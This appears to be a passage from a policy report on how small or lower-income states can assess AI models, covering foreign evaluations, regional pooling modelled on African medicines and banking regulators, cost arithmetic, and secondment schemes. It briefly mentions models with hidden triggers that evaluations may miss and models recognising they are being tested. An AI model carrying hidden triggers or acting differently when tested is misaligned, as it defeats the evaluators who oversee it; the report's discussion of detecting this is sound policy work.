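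The centre's choice of questions is harder to defend. It counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, but a buyer in a third country would also want to know whether American models favour American government narratives. The House committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations might not detect. The same applies to any model with a hidden trigger, including closed American models, whose weights foreign governments cannot inspect.

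Chinese researchers have tested American models too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, evaluated models from both countries for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and manipulation. The laboratory found that no model crossed its "red lines", the level at which it considers a risk intolerable, though most reached its early warning level for persuasion. It did not single out American models as especially dangerous. One report cannot show that Chinese evaluators are more neutral, and this one quickly became dated, but a third country can compare it with the American evaluations.

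For a ministry choosing between suppliers, the most credible findings are those that go against the evaluator's interest, such as an American report of a serious flaw in an American model. Results that evaluators in rival countries reach independently are the next most credible. A finding that suits the evaluator's government may still be correct, as the jailbreaking result probably is, but the ministry should repeat the test, or ask someone else to, before excluding a supplier.

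### A short check on the local system

Even a ministry that trusts a foreign report should ask its supplier for the exact model version, system prompt, connected tools and active filters, and check them against the report. It can then test the finished system with a few hundred questions in local languages, which foreign evaluators are unlikely to have done. If 100 questions produce no dangerous answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a system that fails 3% of the time has roughly a 5% chance of passing 100 questions in a row. If 300 questions produce none, that upper limit falls to about 1%, which may still be too high for a busy clinic line.

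### Making foreign evaluations easier to rely on

Confidential sharing could close some of these gaps, as it has for medicines. A developer would let selected governments read the full version of a risk report or evaluation under an agreement that limits who sees it and what they may copy. The developer would have to consent, and its host government would have to allow the transfer. The events of June and September suggest that the host government might refuse. The receiving state would need secure storage, named staff and a credible penalty for leaks.

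Anthropic said it made its November redactions because the details could help rival developers. A health ministry doesn't compete with Anthropic, so the main concern would be that the ministry might leak the details, and a supervised reading room could reduce that risk. The bigger obstacle is that AI developers have little incentive to share the evidence, because unlike drug companies, they seldom need a regulator's approval to sell their products. A government would therefore have to make access to the evidence a condition of something else the developer wants, most likely a public contract.

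A common report format would cost much less. Each report could begin with the model version, the prompt, tools and safeguards in use, the languages tested, the number of runs and any signs that the model had recognised it was being tested. It could then state who had the right to redact or veto the report and whether any redactions affected the conclusions. METR's redaction statements already do part of this. Developers would need to give each version a stable identifier and announce changes, as drug companies must. Host governments would need to make their institutes use the format even when they test a domestic company. A common format would not provide the agreed methods that Cotra finds missing, and it might make two reports look more comparable than they are.

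The best-practice document the international network completed in July 2026, around its meeting in Seoul, is a step towards such a format. It builds on earlier guidance from NIST, and its advice on making results comparable covers the settings used to generate answers and the criteria used to score them. The UK AI Security Institute summarises shorter pieces that members published with the meeting. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions instead of the model alone, the problem the health ministry faced with its chatbot. France's institute recommends that evaluators with few resources first decide which results would change a decision, then start with light tests and run more thorough ones only if those find something.

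This advice is useful for a small unit, and it is free. But the document is guidance for evaluators, so it doesn't oblige developers to share anything, and it can help readers only if evaluators follow it and report that they did. China is outside the network, so Chinese evaluators didn't help agree on these practices. Members plan to turn next to AI agents, where test set-ups probably differ most.

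Secure access for outside testers addresses the developers' main argument for keeping them out. Hurel and colleagues identify seven kinds of risk that arise when an outsider tests a closed model, from theft of the model to passwords that still work after the project ends. They drew on three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts, including people from frontier companies. They rate the severity of each risk for six kinds of access, from sending ordinary queries to reaching the model's internals, training data or computing infrastructure.

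A rating of this kind lets a developer match its precautions to the access it grants. An evaluator who can only send queries cannot copy the weights but could collect enough answers to help train an imitation, so the developer might limit and log the queries. An evaluator who works with the weights needs much tighter controls. The proposed measures are technical, procedural or contractual, and each is the responsibility of the developer, the evaluator or both. Access should also expire and be limited to what the test requires.

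Google supported the project, and the framework may appeal more to developers than to evaluators who want wider access. The framework also leaves out government regulators and open-weight models. A public institute in a lower-income state could still use it to show a developer what risks its access request creates and how it would control them. The institute would have to pay for those controls, and a long list of them could exclude small teams as effectively as a refusal. The developer would need to offer a secure environment that testers can reach from abroad, and the US government would have to let foreign nationals use it, which in September it was reluctant to do even for Britain.

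## Pooling experts across a region

A secure testing room and the engineers who run it cost nearly the same whether one country uses them or ten. A government that cannot afford them alone may therefore try to share them with its neighbours. Medicines regulators in Africa, telecom regulators in the Caribbean and bank supervisors in both regions have shared experts across borders, some for decades.

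Regional pooling comes in three degrees. Under information sharing, states exchange reports and warnings, but each does its own assessments. Under joint assessment, experts from several states write one assessment, and each government then makes its own decision. Under a common authority, the states hand the decision to a shared body.

If Zambia and Malawi were considering the same chatbot for their clinics, they could share any dangerous answers each had found it giving. They could also test it together and let each health ministry decide whether to buy it, or create a joint body with the power to keep it out of clinics in both countries. Each option would save more than the one before it, but ministers would also give up more control.

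Joint assessment also lets a state have its own people present to question the work while the experts are still doing it, which relying on a foreign report does not.

### ZaZiBoNa

ZaZiBoNa is named after its founders, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia, whose medicines regulators held their first joint meeting in October 2013. All 16 members of the Southern African Development Community (SADC) now belong to it. Nine are "active" members, meaning they have enough staff to assess applications and inspect factories.

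A company must apply to at least two countries, sending each the same file and paying each its fee. Zimbabwe's agency, which coordinates the scheme, assigns one country to write the first assessment (the rapporteur) and another to check it (the co-rapporteur). Assessors from all nine active members then discuss the draft at a joint session. They agree on a single list of questions for the company and, after it answers, on a recommendation.

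The joint recommendation alone does not allow the medicine to be sold. Sithole, Ngum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* that neither this scheme nor its counterparts in East and West Africa have a binding legal framework. Each country sends the questions to the company itself and issues its own registration, with a target of 90 days after the recommendation. In Botswana, a company still has to file the national forms, a cover letter and the recommendation letter, according to BoMRA's *Guideline on Submission of Applications for Registration of ZAZIBONA Collaborative Procedure Approved Products*.

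By December 2021 the scheme had assessed 333 applications, with a median time to recommendation of 12 months against a target of nine. This can't be directly compared with the more than 650 days some members had taken to approve a medicine through their national procedures in 2020, because the 12 months end before the national step begins. *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative Medicines Registration Initiative* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the nine active regulators. All nine reported that the scheme had built their assessors' skills, but only two thought it had shortened approval times. Because the regulators were judging their own scheme, their answers on speed are more convincing than their praise for the training.

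Many recommendations are also not followed by registration. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026), a review of 19 studies and documents, cites a count showing that countries had registered 152 of 235 jointly assessed products, or about 65%.

The nine regulators employed 239 assessors and assigned 94 to ZaZiBoNa. Zimbabwe assigned all 20 of its assessors and Namibia six of its eight, while the Democratic Republic of Congo assigned four of 75. Five regulators complained of an unequal workload. Some agencies sent inexperienced people, partly to train them, and Sithole and colleagues recommend separating training from assessment so that only competent assessors handle real applications. This would improve the assessments but might weaken the benefit that members value most.

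Applications seem to have slowed as well. SADC (2024) put the total at over 350 products after ten years and 44 joint sessions. If the two counts are comparable, the scheme assessed only about 20 more products in the two years after 2021. Companies have some reason not to apply, since six of the nine regulators said the joint process was stricter than some national ones.

### The East African procedure

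The East African Community divides the work by function. Tanzania's agency leads on assessing medicines, Uganda's on inspecting factories, Rwanda's on information systems and Kenya's on quality management. A company applies to Tanzania first. According to the timetable in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the East African Community Joint Assessment Procedure*, Tanzania checks that the file is complete by day 10, two agencies finish the initial review by day 65, and assessors from all seven agencies meet by day 90. (The six countries had seven agencies because Zanzibar has its own.) The assessors may send the company up to three rounds of questions, each expected to last about 180 days. The Community's secretariat should issue the final recommendation by day 300, but it could not meet that deadline if a company used all three rounds.

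In 2015 the Swiss company Roche became the first to apply for a joint assessment, for the cancer drugs bevacizumab and trastuzumab. American regulators had approved both more than ten years earlier, but no East African country had registered either. Tanzania registered them within four months of the joint application, compared with a regional average of about two years before the scheme. Kenya and Uganda followed. Roche could have registered the drugs in every member state but chose only these three, according to Mashingia, Ahonkhai and colleagues (2020), in *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative*.

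Joint reviews have generally become faster. Niyibizi and colleagues report that the median review time fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023, while applications rose from nine to 44 a year. *Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities* (Ngum, Ndomondo-Sigonda and colleagues, 2024) reports about 202 products reviewed and 107 recommended over roughly ten years.

The national step that follows has been much less reliable. Published figures on how long it takes differ widely:

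| Country | Range in Mashingia and colleagues, days | Median in Ngum and colleagues, days |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 60–90 | 515 |
| Uganda | 120–180 | 582 |
| Rwanda | 120–180 | 649 |
| Kenya | 120–180 | 683 |
| Burundi | 334–912 (two products) | 965 |

The figures in these columns differ too much to be measuring the same thing, and the researchers may have counted from different starting points. Niyibizi and colleagues cite a third figure, a median of seven months against a target of three. On any of these measures, most countries missed the target. Ngum and colleagues blame the delays on companies that paid their fees late, national committees that insisted on considering each product again, and agencies with too few reviewers.

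Such delays can drive applicants away. In the survey for *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* (Miletic, Adam and colleagues, 2023), every company reported late national approvals, in some cases more than a year after the joint recommendation. Many concluded that the ordinary national route was faster. Some also disliked the joint procedure because it required evidence that national agencies had been willing to waive, such as proof that a generic reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original medicine.

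The procedure probably did more for expertise than for speed. Burundi has four reviewers and Tanzania has 45. *Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections (2016–2022)* (Mashingia, Aineplan and colleagues, 2025) reports two factory inspectors in Burundi and 92 in Tanzania. The procedure lets Burundi's reviewers work through difficult files with Tanzanian colleagues. In 2012 Rwanda and Zanzibar regulated medicines from offices inside their health ministries. Both have since set up separate agencies, and Rwanda's reached the World Health Organization's (WHO's) maturity level 3 in December 2024. WHO and the two governments were also pushing for reform, so it is hard to say how much the pool contributed.

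Some countries avoid a second review by recognising a neighbour's decision. Zanzibar automatically accepts Tanzania's registrations, and Eswatini, Mauritius and Namibia recognise South Africa's. A country can do this with one law of its own, without the treaty that a binding regional decision would require.

### The African Medicines Agency

The African Union adopted such a treaty in February 2019, to create an African Medicines Agency for the whole continent. The treaty came into force in November 2021, after 15 states had ratified it. Rwanda agreed to host the agency in June 2023, and Delese Darko, formerly head of Ghana's medicines authority, took office as its first director general in October 2025. In January 2026, nearly seven years after the treaty was adopted, the agency formally took over the African Union programme that had coordinated the regional schemes since 2009.

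In *Africa's New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel* (Adepoju, 2026), Darko said that 33 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the treaty by July 2026. South Africa, which has one of the continent's strongest regulators, had not. Darko explained that the agency can really work only with states that have ratified, so it can't help the others or draw on their experts.

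The agency has little funding for a continental body. Health Policy Watch's *Call for 24 Countries to Ratify African Medicines Agency Treaty ‘Without Delay’* reports that each state party owes a seed contribution of $100,000 and that Seychelles promised double. If all 33 states paid the standard amount, the contributions would total $3.3 million. Tanzania's national regulator has an annual budget of about $19 million. The European Union has committed a further €10 million, but the European Medicines Agency's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)* describes this as a grant to the European agency for its work supporting the African one, spread over nearly six years. Darko wants the African agency to fund itself by 2030. The agency has not published a detailed breakdown of its budget or staff, so outsiders cannot tell how many assessors it employs.

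It will depend mostly on assessors from national regulators, whose staff make up its technical committees, starting with the agencies at maturity level 3. It plans to concentrate on vaccines, complex products and medicines of particular importance to public health, and to leave simpler medicines such as paracetamol to national agencies. This is a sensible way to use a small pool of experts, because nearly all countries can assess a painkiller but few have anyone who can assess a new vaccine.

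The first trial of a continental procedure ran from November 2023 to October 2025, before the agency took over the programme behind it. Experts from national agencies assessed 21 products. They listed 12 as suitable for the continent and rejected two, and the companies withdrew the other seven. The European Medicines Agency paid for ten of the assessments, and the Gates Foundation also helped fund the trial. A listing is meant to help national regulators authorise a product, but it does not replace their authorisation.

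Twelve listings in two years is a modest start, but companies withdrew a third of the products before they could be listed, which suggests that the assessors asked demanding questions. *Charting a new course* (Salami and Agogo, 2026) warns the agency against depending on donors or on funders with their own interests, though for now it has little choice.

### Four common authorities

Some small states have gone further and given powers to a shared regulator. The best-known of these regulators in lower-income and small island states oversee telecoms and banks.

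| Body | Members | What it does | What governments keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority | Five island states | Drafts common rules, plans radio spectrum, reviews licence applications | Licences, laws and much of the enforcement |
| Eastern Caribbean Central Bank | Six states and two British territories | Issues the currency, supervises and licenses banks | Supervision of insurers and credit unions; the cost of rescues |
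| West African banking commission | Eight states | Inspects and penalises banks | Historically, the formal licence, with the commission's consent |
| Central African banking commission | Six states | Inspects and penalises banks | Historically, the formal licence, with the commission's consent |

Five states created the telecom authority by treaty in 2000, while they were negotiating together to end the monopoly of the British company Cable & Wireless. Its engineers and economists advise all five governments, so St Vincent, with about 100,000 people, can get a licence application reviewed without employing every specialist itself. But the authority has limited power. Each state kept its own telecom commission and a minister who issues the licences. A common rule takes effect only after each parliament passes it, and the members took many years to start enacting a new communications law that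 the authority had drafted for them. World Bank evaluators credited the reform programme with more competition and cheaper calls, but they could not easily tell whether prices fell because the governments opened the market or because they created the authority, since both happened at about the same time.

The three banking bodies have real powers, and their funding is steady because the regional central banks provide or pay their staff. A finance minister in Guinea-Bissau or the Central African Republic could hardly recruit and pay such a team alone. Even so, International Monetary Fund assessments have repeatedly found that the Central African commission had too few staff for the number of banks it supervises and inspected them too infrequently. Pooling makes better use of the supervisors a region already has, but someone still has to train more of them.

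Regional supervisors also face political interference, but in a different form. One minister cannot easily bully a regional supervisor, because other governments have a say in its leadership. But finance ministers who sit on each other's councils may go easy on a neighbour's failing bank in the hope of the same favour later. The International Monetary Fund's assessments describe weak banks in both African unions, some partly state-owned, that stayed open for years with too little capital. The commissions could identify the problem, but closing a bank required a government to accept the losses.

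The Eastern Caribbean had similar trouble with enforcement. Its central bank took control of ABI Bank in Antigua in July 2011, but another bank did not take over the sound part of the business until November 2015. The central bank had the expertise to see that ABI was failing, but it lacked some of the legal powers it needed until its members reformed their banking laws in 2015. The government of Antigua also had little money for a rescue.

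Supervision has gaps where the states did not agree to pool it. When the insurer British American collapsed in 2009, thousands of Eastern Caribbean policyholders lost access to their savings. Each island supervised insurance separately, so the regional central bank had no authority over the company.

A common authority can also spread a mistake. In 2018, West Africa's regional central bank introduced the complex Basel II and III banking rules in all eight of its member countries, with encouragement from the International Monetary Fund, although many of the banks were poorly prepared. Eight separate regulators would have been slower and less expert, but perhaps one of them would have waited, and the others could have compared their results with that country's.

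### When pooling saves money

Let F be the cost of one assessment to a state that does it alone. If n states share the work equally, each pays F/n. Each also has to pay c, its own cost of coordinating with the others and following up at home, which includes travel to meetings and the national registration step. Pooling is cheaper when

F/n + c < F, which is the same as c < F(1 − 1/n)

In a hypothetical case, five states share an assessment that costs $20,000. Each pays $4,000, so pooling saves money as long as each state's added cost of pooling (c) is below $16,000. If c is $6,000, each state pays $10,000 in total, half the cost of working alone.

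Most of the saving comes from the first few members. With two states the limit on c is 50% of F, with five it is 80%, and with ten it is 90%. Meanwhile c tends to grow with membership, since more states mean more comments, more languages and more calendars to reconcile. Suppose c is $500 for every member of the pool:

| Members | Share of the assessment | Coordination and follow-up | Total for each state |
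|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| 6 | $3,333 | $3,000 | $6,333 |
| 10 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| 16 | $1,250 | $8,000 | $9,250 |

On these assumptions, a pool of six is best. A pool of 16 would still cost less than half as much as working alone, but its members would do better to split into smaller groups or let a few of them do the work for everyone. ZaZiBoNa does something like the latter by giving each file to a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur.

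Real figures for c are hard to find. Niyibizi and colleagues cite a cost of $2,768 for each joint recommendation in ZaZiBoNa, while a presentation published by the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) puts the cost of meetings at $4,500 per product. The presentation leaves out inspections, coordination and the national agencies' own costs, which may well be the largest part. Even small sums can stop a pool if nobody has budgeted for them. *Veterinary medicinal product regulation in sub-Saharan Africa* reports that a version of ZaZiBoNa for animal medicines stalled because the agencies had no assessors to spare and no money for meetings. The scheme has since resumed.

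Delay can outweigh the savings from pooling. In the example of five states that each save $10,000, suppose the joint assessment takes five months longer than a national one, with each month costing a state $3,000. Each state then loses $15,000 to the delay and would have done better alone. For a medicine that saves lives, the monthly loss could be far higher. But a state with a two-year backlog may well get a decision sooner through the pool.

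A pool can survive a little free riding. If one of the five states uses the results without paying, the others' share rises from $4,000 to $5,000, and they still save $9,000 each. If three stop paying, the remaining two spend $16,000 each and have little reason to continue. A state left to pay alone spends $26,000, more than if it had never joined. Pools therefore need a few members who would do most of the work anyway, as Tanzania does in East Africa. They should also distinguish states that won't contribute from those that can't. South Sudan's agency, for example, reviews no applications, so it has no assessors' time to give.

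**Different priorities.** If the five states carry out ten assessments a year, each state pays $100,000. A state that needs only four of them pays $25,000 for each useful one, more than the $20,000 it would spend alone. Medicines pools face this problem because companies decide what to submit. Niyibizi and colleagues report that 28% of essential medicines in Kenya, 40% in Uganda and 50% in Tanzania had no registration, while most registered products were not on the essential list. Even an efficient pool can spend its time reviewing cancer drugs that one company wants to sell while no one applies to register a cheap and badly needed antibiotic.

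All of this assumes that each state could do the assessment alone if it paid F. Many could not, because they have no one with the skills. For them a pool is worth joining even if it is slow and quite expensive, since otherwise they would have no part in any assessment.

### What changes when the pool tests AI models

Countries in a region could pool part of the work of testing AI models. Designing a hacking test, building the software to run it and renting the processors are all part of F, and a region could do this work once because the results are much the same in every country. Translation, checks on the version a ministry has actually bought and tests of local services belong to c because they differ by country.

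Delay is a much bigger problem for pooled AI evaluation than for pooled medicines review. Joint medicines reviews in East Africa took a median of 259 days in 2023, or about eight and a half months. If the cyber tasks that frontier models can complete kept doubling in length every five months, they would be more than three times as long by the end of such a review, before any national decisions had been made. A medicines pool can meet four times a year, with assessors returning to their regular work in between. An AI pool would need a small standing team that can start work the day a model is released, and a larger group of national experts to check the results in their own languages.

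Language makes agreement on priorities harder. At the launch of a new research network in February 2026, Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, said that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that Masakhane works on 50. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what careless translation would miss. In some local languages, a woman whose waters have broken may say something that translates as "thrown away water", and a health chatbot that takes the phrase literally could overlook an emergency. A regional team could build the test and the scoring software, but it would still need someone from each language community to supply phrases like this one.

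### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is the strongest pooled evaluator so far. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in all 27 member states. It can demand documents from developers on behalf of a market of about 450 million people, while a small member state like Malta could hardly make an American developer hand them over on its own. The Act also lets the Office request access to a model, evaluate it or appoint outside experts to evaluate it, and have the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

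Small member states get help from the AI Office as well as a share in its decisions. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts who can warn the office about a dangerous model. National authorities can also call on these experts for help, possibly for a fee. If a national regulator is investigating a product and cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the office to obtain it. In the terms used above, the EU pays most of F out of its common budget and leaves each member a fairly small c.

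The office's testing experience is less impressive than its legal powers. It ran hacking tests in the July 2025 joint exercise, but under Britain's lead. The Commission has said the office has more than 125 staff, but they include lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI, so the office may well have fewer testers than Britain's institute. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million in contracts for outside help in assessing risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Hiring contractors gets tests done sooner, but the contractors will keep much of what they learn.

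The office will not meet every local need either. Malta cannot direct it to test a benefits chatbot in Maltese, and national authorities still supervise most AI systems in use. Other regions would struggle to copy it. When the EU created the office, it already had a common market, a court that could overrule member states and its own budget. The African medicines schemes have run for more than a decade without a binding decision because their regions have no comparable common market or court.

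### Networks in Asia, Africa and the wider Global South

Outside Europe, governments have announced regional bodies much faster than they have built them. Leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) backed an ASEAN AI Safety Network at their summit in October 2025, which gave it a useful political mandate but no testers. ASEAN's existing guides on AI are voluntary, and Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, describe the association as building a regional buffer out of soft law. Singapore has organised the region's documented testing so far and supplied most of the staff, though people from other members have taken part. If the ASEAN network begins testing, it will probably depend on Singapore much as the East African procedure depends on Tanzania.

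The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, is a plan for member states until 2030. Its early years are for setting up governance and raising money, and it does not create a testing institute. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments also backed a proposed $60 billion fund for AI. The $60 billion was a target, and a fund of any size would have to cover data centres, skills and start-ups before much of it reached evaluators. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in Africa, less than 6% of the American total. The African Medicines Agency is a useful guide to the likely pace of building a regional institution. The African Union worked for ten years to harmonise medicines regulation before it adopted the agency's treaty, and the agency took nearly seven more years to open.

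The five founders of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI are research and civil-society organisations, including Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at IIT Madras and ITS Rio in Brazil. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), they announced five projects for the following year: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for public procurement, new evaluation methods, and tests of AI tools for health workers. These projects are well chosen because they concentrate on the risks that vary most between countries. At the launch, however, the founders gave no headcount or budget and had no results to report yet.

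Because the network is independent of governments, it can publish a finding that would embarrass a health minister, and it needs no treaty. But it has no power to demand access to a model or to act on its findings, and its members will have to keep raising money. Urvashi Aneja, who leads Digital Futures Lab, argued that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, so civil-society groups can bring evidence from places where people are already using the systems. A ministry without testers could use that evidence if someone on its staff can judge it.

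So far, none of these three efforts has shown that it has a paid team testing frontier models, a multi-year budget or a published evaluation of its own. The African Union and ASEAN have more authority than the research network, but the network has a more specific work plan.

The number of such bodies could itself become a problem. At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras pointed out that several AI safety networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the United Nations, and asked them to coordinate. A lower-income state may have only three people who can evaluate a model. If each network invites one of them to its meetings, every additional network leaves them less time for testing.

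### Could the United Nations run a wider pool?

A United Nations body could include states whose neighbours have no more experts than they do. In 2024 the General Assembly passed two resolutions calling for help with AI capacity in developing countries. In August 2025 it agreed to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members assess existing research and do not run tests. A small ministry could use their reports to decide what to worry about, but not to find out whether a particular chatbot is safe.

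Proposals for money and shared facilities go further. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN secretary-general recommended a global fund for AI and a network of centres that would offer training, computing power and data. The secretary-general, António Guterres, later set a target of $3 billion for such a fund, which would rely on voluntary contributions from governments and companies. Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, propose a multilateral financing window and mutual recognition of regional testing tools. They argue that inclusion means enabling countries to evaluate models and regulate purchases, rather than adding them to lists of signatories. Their argument is sound, though China has diplomatic reasons to champion this cause.

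The World Health Organization's prequalification programme shows that a UN agency can do detailed technical work with borrowed experts. National regulators send assessors to its sessions, and Darko says a high proportion of them are African. In its early years, the East African scheme sent staff to Copenhagen to assess medicines alongside the programme's assessors. Companies submit their files because UN agencies and other large buyers use the results to decide what to purchase.

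A UN programme for AI could likewise start with products that aid agencies and development banks pay for. Before a children's fund bought a tutoring system for schools in twenty countries, a pool of national experts could test it in the main languages and share the full report with each education ministry. The developer would have a reason to cooperate, and each state would still decide for itself whether to use the product. The programme could start with a few dozen people and the open-weight models that some of these products run on.

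A UN body would find it much harder to test closed frontier models before release, because developers would have to share their most sensitive systems with an organisation that answers to nearly every government, including those of rival powers. In September 2026 the White House was unwilling to let even Britain's institute have new American models first, and it would presumably object far more strongly to a UN laboratory with Chinese and Russian staff. The body also could not easily give results on hacking or biological weapons to some members and withhold them from others. A regional group of a few states that already trust each other would have a better chance of getting access to the models, though no group outside Europe has yet built a team to test them.

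## Secondment and embedded experts

A state that cannot build its own testing unit or wait for a regional one can still borrow experts. Secondment places an expert from one organisation in another for a fixed period, and it can run in either direction. If Kenya sends an engineer to the British institute for six months, it does without one of its few engineers during that time, but the engineer may return more skilled. If Britain sends an engineer to Nairobi, the work starts at once, but Kenya may lose the expertise when the engineer leaves.

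| Form | Who usually pays | Who directs the daily work | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an official to a stronger agency | A donor or the receiving agency; the home agency often keeps paying the salary | The receiving agency | The official's skill, if they return and get to use it |
| Hosting a foreign adviser | A donor or international body | The host, though the adviser also answers to the sender | Systems the adviser built and whatever colleagues learned |
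| Pairing two agencies | A donor, with both agencies giving staff time | Managers in both, under a shared plan | Common procedures and people to call for advice |
| Placing fellows | A donor and the host | The host | Much the same as with an adviser, from someone more junior |
| Borrowing a company's staff | The company, the host or both | The host, at least on paper | Knowledge of the industry for the host, and of the host for the company |

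Donors tend to describe all five as "capacity building", even though an expert can do a lot of work during a placement without leaving any skill behind.

### Officials sent abroad to learn

WHO's prequalification programme brings in assessors from low- and middle-income countries to work beside its own experts. Mubangizi (2022), in *WHO Prequalification*, counts 43 of them by August 2022. Each stayed three to four months, which adds up to roughly 11 to 14 years of supervised practice, and the programme paid from its own budget. WHO's *Capacity Building* adds that they promote prequalification when they get home, which partly benefits WHO. Zimbabwe's regulator places assessors with the programme and with Germany's federal medicines agency, according to *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*. The number of placements doesn't measure what the assessors could do afterwards.

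*The Pivotal Role of Quality Technical Structures for Clinical Trials Oversight* (Sekyere, Škrnjug-Yudov and colleagues, 2022) reports what trainees did after they returned home. In 2019 a German government programme funded nine regulators from eight African countries to spend four weeks at Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority, learning to oversee clinical trials. Three to four months later, four of the nine had both used the training in their work on trials and taught it to colleagues. After 15 months, seven had done both, and all nine were still in the same job.

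One exception was an official who normally worked on registering medicines and helped with trials only when needed. That official reported no improvement in trial oversight, even though plenty of trials were under way in the country. Several others began using the training only after their agencies had adopted better guidelines, which a different international partner had helped to write, so the guidelines may explain some of the improvement credited to the course. Sekyere and colleagues work for the German institute that ran the sponsorship, and their study had no comparison group. It is better evidence for choosing the right person, and giving that person something to apply the training to, than for the effectiveness of a four-week course.

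People on longer placements may not come back. *Research Capacity Strengthening in Low and Middle Income Countries* (Käser, Maure and colleagues, 2016) evaluated a WHO programme that placed researchers for a year, mostly in drug companies. Of the 42 researchers placed between 1999 and 2013, 40 rejoined their home institutions. The programme required fellows to return for at least a year, and their employers had agreed to take them back at their old level or higher. Even so, eight of the 21 fellows surveyed called their return problematic, and three said the problems were never resolved.

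The fellows were researchers, and a regulator's staff might behave differently. The return rate also counts someone who leaves in the thirteenth month as a success. Only three of 25 representatives of the home institutions answered the survey, so the evaluators learned much more about what the fellows gained than about what their employers gained.

Confidentiality limits what a host can teach. In *Collaborative training of regulators as an approach for strengthening regulatory systems*, Dehaghi, Broojerdi and colleagues (2023) interviewed 34 trainees from 17 agencies, six months to four years after they took courses that WHO runs with the Swiss regulator. Many had changed how their agencies worked, and some, for instance, had stopped repeating laboratory analyses when a company renewed a registration. But trainees also described managers who resisted change and experienced colleagues who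 left, and one agency had only two regulators. Trainees wanted more practice and fewer lectures, but the Swiss trainers could not easily offer this because the files on real products belonged to companies. Dehaghi and colleagues suggest using invented files instead. WHO funded the study, and two of the researchers who analysed the interviews had helped organise the training.

European agencies are now attempting this on a larger scale. The EMA has awarded 11 grants for agencies in eight European countries to train regulators from nine African countries by October 2027. The regulators will learn to assess medicines, inspect factories and monitor side effects. It is too early for results, and they may be hard to measure. *Capacity building in medicines development and regulation in Africa* finds that the field still needs validated tools to show whether training has a lasting effect.

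### Advisers and paired agencies

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) places resident advisers in central banks and finance ministries, often for a year or more. It also runs regional centres, such as the one it opened in Dar es Salaam in 2002, whose advisers on bank supervision, tax and public spending travel between several countries. Donors pay much of the cost and member governments contribute. A regional adviser gains useful experience from seeing the same problem in half a dozen central banks, but each bank gets only a few weeks of the adviser's year. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, in *The IMF and Capacity Development* (2022), judged this kind of help broadly effective but criticised how the Fund tracked its results.

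In the European Union's twinning scheme, which began in 1998, civil servants from a member state help a counterpart agency in a country that hopes to join the EU or lies near it. One of them moves there for at least a year, while others make short visits. The EU pays, and both agencies commit to specific results, such as a new law and staff who can apply it. Telecom regulators in several neighbouring countries have used the scheme. The European Court of Auditors examined it in 2003 and found that projects had helped but often fell short of the results set in their contracts. The candidate countries had a powerful reason to make the changes last because they wanted to join the EU, and they had a settled body of law to copy, whereas an AI unit in Lusaka would have neither such an incentive nor such a model.

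Pairing agencies can be much simpler. In 2015, French-speaking and English-speaking medicines regulators in West Africa began exchanging staff for two weeks to a month at a time. *Best practices in the African Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* reports interviews with 12 participants in four regional schemes. Five named pairing as a good practice, and four of those five had used it and thought it had strengthened the weaker agencies. Visiting staff probably can't become experts by watching colleagues for a few weeks, but they may learn whether to trust their colleagues' reports, which matters if one agency later relies on the other.

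### The ODI fellows

The ODI Fellowship Scheme, run by a London think tank, has the longest record of placing junior experts inside governments. It has sent more than 1,300 economists and statisticians abroad since 1963 and was still recruiting for postings from 2026 to 2028, according to ODI Global's *ODI Fellowship Scheme 2026*. A posting lasts two years. The host government, rather than the donor, employs and manages the fellow (ODI 2023).

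Ecorys' *The ODI Fellowship Scheme* (2021), an evaluation that the British government commissioned, covers 266 fellows in 37 countries between 2015 and 2020. The scheme cost £23 million over that period, or about £86,000 per fellow, and Britain paid 86% of it. The evaluators surveyed 281 fellows and 142 supervisors, held 120 interviews and studied four countries closely. They found strong evidence that fellows helped the people and teams around them, but "only modest evidence" that their contributions could last, partly because staff turnover in the host ministries was high.

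Two cases show the difference between benefiting from an expert's work and learning the expert's skills. In Rwanda, a fellow showed colleagues that the country had overestimated its future demand for electricity, and the government later halved its target for investment in power stations. That saved a lot of money whether or not anyone learned to forecast demand. In Uganda, a fellow joined a new department for managing public debt. Ecorys' *Evaluation of the ODI Fellowship Scheme* (2021) describes how she spent her first year building a debt database and other systems, and her second teaching colleagues to use them, including in weekly formal training. By the end, the department no longer needed a fellow.

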